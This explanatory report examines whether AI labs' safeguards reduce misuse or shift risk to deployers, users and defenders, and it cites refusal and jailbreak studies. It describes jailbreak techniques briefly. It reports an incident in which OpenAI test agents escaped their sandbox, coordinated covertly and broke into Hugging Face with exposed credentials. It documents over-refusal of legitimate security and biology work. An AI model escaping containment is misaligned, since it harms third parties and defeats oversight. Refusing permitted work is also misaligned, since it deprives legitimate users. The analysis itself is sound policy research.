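# Do Frontier Lab Safety Measures Reduce Risk or Shift It to Deployers and Users?

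## The safety measures, the people downstream, and what shifting risk means

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models can write software, answer questions about biology and find security flaws in code, and criminals can use all of these skills as well as engineers can. The labs therefore use safeguards, which are measures in the model or the service around it that make the model harder to misuse. Few people deny that safeguards block some harmful requests, but there is disagreement about what this achieves. Someone who can't get help from one model may give up or may get the same help from another, and any harm that still occurs may fall on the lab, its customers or strangers.

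### The main safeguards

Refusal training means training a model to decline harmful requests. After the model has learned from a vast body of text, the lab trains it further on demonstrations and on people's ratings of its answers. Developers also attack their own model and then train it on the attacks that worked. All this training changes the model's parameters (or "weights"), the numbers that determine how it responds, so the effects go wherever the model goes. Many attacks still get past it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attacks, known as jailbreaks, on leading models. Some jailbreaks put the request in a language that was rare in the training data, and others split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

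A filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic set the filters to catch some requests that were probably harmless so that harmful ones would be less likely to get through. This leads to false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. According to the company's early figures, the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including both correct and mistaken blocks.

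A usage policy is the set of contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone, sets extra requirements for uses that put individuals at elevated risk, and adds rules for cases such as consumer chatbots and products for minors. These terms don't prevent misuse by themselves, but they give the lab grounds to monitor its customers and close accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025.

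Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, starting with a small or vetted group. In June, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with the filters on, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split for their successors in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a similar plan for its model Astra, in which a few testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first and more defenders would follow through an access program.

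### From the lab to the tenant

Suppose a rental agency wants to help landlords write to their tenants. A lab has trained a language model, and a cloud company runs it. A property-software firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on selected data, using several thousand letters about leaks, deposits and late rent. The agency offers the resulting assistant on its website. The agency is the deployer, the organization that uses a model in its own product or operations. A landlord, the user, types a request, and a tenant reads the letter. Now suppose one of the landlords is a fraudster using a false name, who asks for a letter in the agency's house style telling tenants to pay next month's rent into a new bank account.

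Even with every safeguard in place at the lab, the request is hard to judge because landlords do change banks. If the fraudster asks outright for a scam letter, refusal training or a filter should catch it, but a politely worded request looks just like an honest one, so the lab has to block both or allow both.

Involving a cloud company changes little as long as the model stays hosted, meaning that people can reach it only through a company's service, where the company can monitor use and withdraw access. The lab's controls can extend to a partner's machines. Anthropic, for example, requires all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, on other companies' platforms as well as its own. A lab can also switch a model off. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way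 to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

The software firm can begin to undo the lab's safety work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that such firms can raise risk deliberately, by evading safeguards, or accidentally, by improving an ability that also helps abusers. Fine-tuning the assistant on several thousand obliging letters might well teach it to write whatever a landlord asks for. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from hosted models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to both Llama-2, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only as a service. A filter outside the model survives fine-tuning, as long as requests still pass through it. The firm may also know too little about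 the underlying model to judge what it has changed, and the lab cannot foresee every change its customers will make.

The agency knows which accounts are a week old and which landlord owns which apartment, and nobody further up the chain does. Holding back any letter with new bank details until someone has phoned the landlord would probably stop more of this fraud than anything the lab could do. The lab's usage policy reaches the agency only as a contract term passed from firm to firm.

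Users encounter whatever safeguards are left, and can always try another tool. Honest users have a different problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best how they will use a system, but may not know about failure modes that arose earlier in the chain. The tenant is in a worse position than any of them, with no defense except ordinary suspicion of letters about bank accounts, and as a third party has neither accepted any terms nor chosen a model.

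The EU's AI Act uses different names for these parties. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the Act's definitions to 1,901 real incidents. Under those definitions, the software firm would be the "provider" if it sells the assistant under its own name, the agency would be the "deployer", and the lab would be an "upstream provider" if the harm involved its model.

Most of this changes with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. The lab's filter, monitoring and account bans no longer apply, because they were part of its hosted service. The usage policy is reduced to a license, and the lab cannot see when someone breaches it. Staged release ends once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the model, but it is often easy to reverse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,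 a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Other people have gone further and fine-tuned models specifically to disable safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of such open-weight text models.

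Model size still limits misuse. The largest open-weight models need hardware and expertise, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects their misuse to concentrate among well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about cyberattacks, but offers very little reassurance about the rent letter, because a small model can write it.

Open weights also have advantages for the people downstream. The agency could keep its tenants' data on its own machines, add its own filters, and rely on a model that nobody can change or withdraw. An agency that had built its assistant on Fable 5 would have lost it for nearly three weeks in June.

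### Three things that "shift" can mean

People who say safeguards shift risk may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one usually isn't evidence for the others.

Displacement is blocked misuse that reappears with another tool, target or method. A fraudster refused by an assistant might download an open-weight model or write a scam letter by hand. How much displacement to expect depends on who the misusers are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions that separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunists. Sophisticated adversaries can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, or wait for a comparable foreign model. Opportunists have few such options and mostly use what is easy to reach. If that is right, safeguards are least effective against the most dangerous people and most effective against opportunists, who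 may still cause much of the harm.

Burden transfer moves the cost of harm, or the duty to prevent it, from one party to another. If a contract makes the agency responsible for every letter, the lab's expected costs fall and the agency's rise, but the tenant still loses the same month's rent. Burden transfer changes total harm only by changing incentives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the standard rule from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law: liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost, and where several parties could each reduce it, exempting any of them encourages that party to do too little. In Commey's model, the lab maximizes its profit minus χ (chi) times the harm, where χ is the share of harm that the lab itself bears. At χ = 0, the lab has no financial reason to prevent any harm.

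Transferring risk can therefore be good. The agency is the one that can phone the landlord, and making it pay for fraud gives it a reason to do so. A transfer is objectionable when it puts the cost on someone who can do little about the risk. Blaming the machine doesn't avoid deciding who should bear the cost, because software doesn't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that any fault assigned to an AI system most likely ends up with the deployer or user, as higher liability, or with the victim, as lower compensation.

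Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected. For example, the agency stops phoning landlords because it believes the lab screens for fraud, or the tenant trusts a letter because it came through an official portal. Burden transfer can look the same from outside, since somebody drops a precaution in both cases, but the cause is different. In risk compensation the person is mistaken about the danger, or at least more confident than before, while in burden transfer the person may see the danger clearly and know that someone else will bear the harm.

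### An accounting of net harm

One line of arithmetic keeps these effects apart:

Net harm avoided = M·b·(1 − s·q) − D − K

M is the harm that people attempt through the lab's model, measured in any consistent unit, such as dollars or victims. The safeguards block a share b of it. Of that blocked harm, s is the share whose perpetrators switch to another tool, and q is how harmful the substitute is relative to the original, so q = 1 means equally harmful and q = 0 means harmless. D is the harm added by hampering defenders, for instance when a false refusal keeps an engineer from finding a security hole before a thief does. K is the harm added by people taking less care.

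Suppose, with invented numbers, that M = 100, b = 0.8, s = 0.5, q = 0.6, D = 10 and K = 6. The safeguards block 80 units of harm. The people responsible for 40 of those units switch to a weaker tool and do 24 units of harm with it, so 56 units are avoided. Subtracting 16 for D and K leaves a net reduction of 40. Total harm falls from 100 units to 60, made up of the 20 that were never blocked, the 24 displaced, and the 16 from hampered defenders and careless users. A lab that counted only what it had blocked would report a reduction of 80, twice the true figure.

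The gain vanishes when s·q reaches 0.8, since 80 × 0.2 = 16. With q at 0.6, the safeguards in this example would still leave a gain of 16 even if every blocked abuser switched tools. A better substitute could erase that gain, which is why the open-weight lag matters. This lag is the time between a hosted model showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it, which AISI estimates at four to seven months for hacking skills. As the lag shrinks, q rises toward 1.

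Displacement alone can cancel the gain from safeguards, but it can cause a net loss only if the substitute is more harmful than the original. With D and K set to zero, the formula becomes M·b·(1 − s·q). Since s is a share and cannot exceed 1, the result is negative only if q is above 1. This could happen if a criminal who leaves a monitored service fine-tunes an open-weight model for fraud and shares it with others. But if q were 1.25, for example, more than four fifths of the blocked harm would have to move before the safeguards did net damage. Safeguards therefore make things worse overall only if the substitute is unusually harmful or if D or K is large.

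In the events that led to the June export controls, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, so q was about 1 for this task. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and conceded that the filter also flags more innocent coding and debugging. Judged on this behavior alone, the filter's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits, because it stops only abusers who would not bother to switch models, and it raises D. Anthropic argues that a wide safety margin guards against misuse of more dangerous abilities that weaker models lack. That argument is reasonable, but it means the case for the filter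 depends on b and q for those other abilities.

The formula has no separate term for burden transfer. If a new contract frees the agency from compensating tenants, the 60 units at first stay at 60, but different people bear them. If the agency then stops making its phone calls, which had been preventing 10 units of harm, K rises from 6 to 16 and the net gain falls from 40 to 30. The formula also ignores time, so it treats a fraud that a safeguard postpones by six months like one that happens today, although the delay may help defenders considerably if they use it.

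### Who argues what

Much of the public argument is about the size of these terms. The labs stress b. Anthropic acknowledges that it probably can't rule out every jailbreak, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Government institutes add an argument about time. AISI describes the open-weight lag as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before the same abilities circulate without safeguards. A lab can estimate b from its own tests and logs, but it can't estimate s or q from them because they don't cover what people do after they switch.

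Advocates of open models stress D. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restricting downloads closes one route to a model without safeguards but leaves hosted fine-tuning open. Commey formalizes the worry about defenders: restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the illustrative baseline of Commey's model, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. Commey cautions that this does not make release the better policy, since casual misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh it. The analysis also implies that removable safeguards on an open-weight model are worth having if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they slow down, even though any expert can remove them. The labs do not deny that D exists. OpenAI warned before Astra's release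 that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

Liability reformers are mainly concerned with who pays and how that affects everyone's incentives. They object that contracts push costs downstream. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that product-liability rules are hard to apply to the provider of a defective model, and that contracts divide losses between provider and deployer but leave out the person harmed. In the rental example, that person is the tenant, who has no contract with the lab, the cloud company or the software firm.

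## What refusal training and filters stop, and whom they stop by mistake

A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time. At each step it gives every possible next fragment a probability, based on the request and what it has written so far, and the software running it picks from the more likely ones. Refusal training changes these probabilities. The lab trains the model on demonstrations that pair harmful requests with refusals, until it is likely to begin its answer to such requests with a refusal. The lab also has people compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, and adjusts the main model toward answers that score well. If the raters mark down needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, the training pushes the model both toward and away from refusing, and it ends up somewhere in between.

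Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, and resemblance is a matter of degree. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which security questions models would refuse. One predictor, which looked for alarming words such as "exploit" and for claims of authorization, scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Another scored 0.83 using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. So refusals seem to depend on how close a request is in meaning to harmful text. This is more sophisticated than a list of banned words, but it doesn't help people whose legitimate requests mean nearly the same thing as an attacker's.

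Filters add a second check. To make one, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's staff write rules separating allowed content from blocked content, develop training examples from the rules, train a small model on the examples, and test whether it still catches what it should. Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model, while other companies return an error. If a filter blocks a request before the main model starts, the main model can't apply its own judgment, which might have been better.

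A filter of this kind typically gives each text a score, and the lab chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab receives a million biology requests, 100 of them from people who mean harm. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. More than 99% of its blocks are mistakes, although the filter is accurate by most standards. Those mistakes could still be justified if one of the 95 requests would have led to an epidemic. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

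Better engineering can reduce these mistakes but can't eliminate them, because both safeguards work from text and, as with the rent letter, honest and dishonest requests can read the same. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner could ask the same questions as those scientists, and would have good reason to present them as drug research.

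### What happens when a terrorist asks

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, published on July 1, 2026 by the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, is a pilot test of how 27 models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It covers nearly 2,500 responses, each to a single question in English with no follow-up or jailbreak. Some questions included a stated harmful purpose, some a claimed research purpose, and some no purpose. Graders counted an answer as useful to an attacker only if it went beyond what a web search would easily find.

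The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. The developers had apparently focused their training on the most obvious dangers.

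These averages are a poor guide to any particular product. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and third parties had deliberately removed the safety training from two of those. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but leaving them out would raise the rate of outright refusal only from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model answered the same number of questions. Claude, which Anthropic hosts, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so whether a model was hosted or open-weight did not determine its rank.

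In the pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed the stated purpose from openly harmful to research and left the technical content alone. Few real attackers would admit to a harmful purpose, so the 42% is the better guide to compliance with anyone willing to lie. A developer who uses requests that declare bad intentions to measure b, the share of harm blocked in the previous section's accounting, will therefore overestimate it considerably.

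The numbers are best treated as rough, because Tech Against Terrorism paid for the work itself and graded it against its own list of 151 misuses, of which the pilot covered 26. It also offers to help developers build that list into their testing, so it stands to gain from showing that existing tests miss terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, is also chief executive of QuantSpark AI. The group describes its results as a minimum, since a real user could rephrase and try again. That is a fair claim about getting answers out of models, but grading text can't show whether those answers would bring anyone closer to carrying out an attack.

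Some of the leading hosted models have become harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak that worked across harmful biology requests on the newer model, but they did find one, as they had on every system they had tested. The best safeguards now take a skilled attacker hours to get past instead of minutes, which is enough to deter many people.

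### The break-in at Hugging Face

A false refusal does the lab very little harm, but the person refused loses time, and people who depend on that person's work may lose protection. This happened to a company during an attack in July 2026.

The attack began inside OpenAI, which was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the models with weaker refusals and without the filters its customers face because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. They were working as agents, carrying out long chains of actions on their own, and they got online by exploiting a flaw in the software that delivered code packages to them. They also used that software as a message board to share discoveries.

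Some of the agents searched for solutions to their tasks and settled on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent found login credentials on July 10 that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. On July 11 agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by July 12 they had reached several of its computer clusters. Most already had the answers they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found them, which it didn't, so the break-in earned them no extra points.

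According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped to flag an intrusion. Staff then had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to find out which events were serious, which were decoys, and which credentials the intruder had touched. They turned to leading hosted models, but the work meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked it. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

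The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose safeguards evidently did not block the work. They ran it on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials or the attacker's data outside the company. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

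Commentators drew broad conclusions from the case. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security." Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) took the case as evidence that open models make cyber defense easier, though he accepted that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Sherman (2026) concluded more narrowly in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that policymakers should check whether American models are useful to American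 defenders before restricting Chinese ones.

Hugging Face was more cautious than its admirers. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before they need it. The facts support this caution. The incident can't be used to judge how well filters stop outside attackers, because OpenAI had turned its filters off, and it didn't involve a criminal who had moved to an open-weight model to escape them. It is evidence about D, the harm added by hampering defenders, but it is only one case, and it ended fairly well. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and it had the engineers and hardware to run a large model at short notice. A hospital or a small manufacturer might have had no second option. Hugging Face did not report how much time the detour took.

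### How often safeguards block legitimate work

SC Media quoted a security practitioner who had similar trouble to Hugging Face. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the guardrails on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. Users who do this remain Anthropic customers but work with an older model.

The best-documented rates of mistaken refusal in security work come from Campbell and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests from a national competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting deflections and advice too generic to be useful as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analyzing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening a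 system (closing off weak points before someone uses them).

The models in that study date from 2024, so the percentages describe systems that few professionals still rely on. The models refused none of the students' requests for help with logs, which Campbell and colleagues attribute to how little the wording of such requests overlaps with the language of attacks. Hugging Face's log, by contrast, was full of real attack commands, so a normally harmless task looked suspicious because an attack was under way. If that is typical, the average false-refusal rate understates the harm, because refusals will be more common in emergencies.

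The models refused 21.8% of requests when students said they were defenders or had permission, and 11.6% when they said neither. Students who made these claims may have been asking for riskier things, but when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to have authorization, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. In the terrorism pilot, models were more likely to comply when users claimed to be doing research than when they admitted bad intent. This is compatible with the first finding, because the pilot compared a good reason with a terrible one rather than with no reason. In both cases, the models responded to claims that anyone could make and that they couldn't check.

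In biology the measured rates are higher and more recent. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in their target. The target might be an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the dual-use version, where the knowledge could serve medicine or weapons. In May 2026 they put these requests to 19 models, five times each, along with 15 separate requests that any careful model should refuse. Youden's J is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones scores 1.

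| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Clearly harmful requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled. Refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100% and could not rise. On this test, the tightening therefore increased D without improving b. It might have made the model harder to jailbreak, but the test doesn't measure that. Grok's row suggests that a model can refuse openly harmful requests without turning away many ordinary researchers. A weakness of J is that it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct,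 even though these requests came with a plausible research purpose and some people who send such requests are developing vaccines.

Disguised requests are harder to stop. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, alongside 61 routine tasks based on published research. In one routine task, the user asks for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. In one concealed-hazard task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the model can discover that it is a toxin only by reading the attached file. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

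The likely reason is that most of the blocks came from filters reacting to the wording of the request. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across the combinations (0.91). A developer that made its system stricter would probably have caught more hidden hazards, but only by also turning away more honest biologists. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognized slightly more of the concealed hazards, though the filters left few cases to base this comparison on.

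The two biology studies are better evidence of how filters fail than of how often they fail, since neither gives the error rate a typical scientist would encounter. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that "often carry surface markers of risk" and wrote the dangerous tasks without those markers, so any filter that relies on wording was bound to do badly. Both teams work for companies, and LatchBio, which employs several of Wintermute's colleagues, ran the tests on its own platform.

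Even a low refusal rate can seriously disrupt an agent's work. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of automated protein design ends the whole process. If an agent needs 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of refusal, it will finish only about 36% of the time.

Labs can lower the rate of mistaken refusals. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and reported that the filter then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Most of the benefit went to clinicians and to people asking about lab results, symptoms and coursework. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining refusals therefore mainly affect the specialists who could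 do the most with the model.

### Checking the person instead of the text

The labs' answer to this problem is verified access. When a request doesn't reveal who is asking, the lab can check the user's identity separately and relax the safeguards for people it has verified. Whether a refusal is correct then depends on the user. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes in its test a category of requests that models should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers.

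Trusted access began with security, where OpenAI launched a pilot program in February, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June, OpenAI began to let approved security vendors build the less restricted model into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This could matter more than the number of approved users, because most organizations buy their security from someone else and would never apply themselves.

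In September, OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in credits for its models, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. By November, NATO was processing up to 300 billion word fragments a month with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set, but Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it would go first to a small number of approved customers.

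Verified access lowers D without lowering b for anonymous users, which adjusting a filter's cut-off can't do. But an account with fewer safeguards is worth stealing, and a verified professional can still be dishonest, so OpenAI combines identity checks with monitoring. The larger difficulty for defenders is timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window," much like AISI's preparation period, and a defender who is still waiting for approval can't use it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program only after the attack, and the announcement came on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had published its findings. If one of the best-known companies in AI lacked this access when it needed it, many ordinary companies probably lack it too.

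Biologists have a parallel route through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Mythos is the less restricted counterpart of Fable, so the program should narrow the gap the company conceded in August, at least for people whose credentials are easy to check.

Others don't fit the forms so well. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an immunology PhD student in the United States complained that restrictions affected half of their work. The student's department was paying for the subscription, but the account was personal. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist who had answered a call from Nigeria's government for Lassa fever vaccines describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance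 through an established design method and finding that safeguards restricted the work. These are single accounts that nobody has checked, and an AI lab might have had good reason to be wary of either request. But a graduate student with a personal account and a small laboratory in a country with Lassa outbreaks are the kind of legitimate users that a program built around institutions will tend to reach last.

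## Usage policies, monitoring and account bans

Refusal training and filters mostly work on one request at a time. A lab that hosts its model can also monitor what an account does over days or weeks. One request for a landlord's letter about new bank details looks ordinary, but requests for forty such letters, from different landlords with the same bank account, may indicate fraud. Labs use this monitoring to enforce their usage policies.

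### What the terms forbid

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. All 30 policies banned illegal content, 26 banned misinformation and 21 banned content that harms children, but only seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 prohibitions, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. Yet the institute's Falcon3 was one of the two safest models in the 2026 terrorism pilot, so a short policy doesn't imply a permissive model.

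Developers of open-weight models listed slightly more prohibitions on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 versus 20). Klyman suggests this is partly because a prohibition is little burden to a developer that has no way to enforce it.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five large developers, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in November 2025 and found that they still differed. All five banned illegal activity, incitement to violence and endangering children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had terms about designing weapons, and DeepSeek had none specifically about fraud. These gaps matter less where the general ban on illegal activity covers the same use, as it does for fraud. But they may still affect what developers prepare for. Klyman argues that developers put less effort into training models to refuse a use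 when few policies mention it.

Vague clauses are a bigger problem for legitimate users. OpenAI's terms required its approval for national security or intelligence work, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. Anthropic's terms prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which might rule out a study of loneliness in social media posts. Three of the companies restricted impersonating humans, which some psychology experiments require. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They analyzed contracts but did not interview researchers, so they can't say how many projects the terms have stopped. But a researcher who misreads a clause could lose the whole account, a harsher penalty than a refusal.

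Both studies also argue that usage policies shift responsibility onto users. OpenAI's terms said its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and left users to comply with the relevant laws. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Klyman gives the example of self-harm. A developer can reasonably hold someone responsible for spreading content that encourages it, but a person in crisis who turns to a chatbot for help is in no position to police its answers. A clause that makes this person responsible transfers the burden to someone who can do very little about the risk.

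### How a lab finds and bans an account

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a typical case. WhatsApp staff gave OpenAI a lead about a group of scammers, probably working in or around Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI's investigators found a network of ChatGPT accounts used to write messages for fake dating profiles, pose as investment experts and police officers, and forge passports and legal notices. The company banned the accounts, shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

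The same accounts had used ChatGPT for office work, such as recording employees' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing the scam messages may have been victims of trafficking. A ban takes a useful tool away from such an operation but by itself leaves the compound and its managers in place.

Many investigations start when the company's own classifiers, small models like the filters in the previous section, flag suspicious activity for staff to examine. Staff can then use what they learn to improve the safeguards. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google disables malicious accounts and uses its findings to update both its classifiers and its models. A ban can therefore be useful even if the banned person returns the next day, because the company may recognize the same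 method when someone else tries it.

None of this works for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Klyman notes that even the license may not be enforceable, since it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters. Businesses will probably follow the license anyway because their lawyers will insist on it, but fraudsters don't have that reason to comply.

Companies used to reveal very little about enforcement. Klyman cites a 2024 review in which only 10 of 14 developers disclosed any high-level details, and Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now publish detailed case studies, though they choose which cases to include.

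### What 832 banned hackers were doing

Anthropic has also published statistics on accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 of these accounts, banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, summarized what each had done, and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

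They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Anthropic adds its components instead, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. That is sensible if the aim is to decide whom to investigate. But the score measures how worrying a case is, and Guru and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It can't be converted into M, the attempted harm in the earlier accounting.

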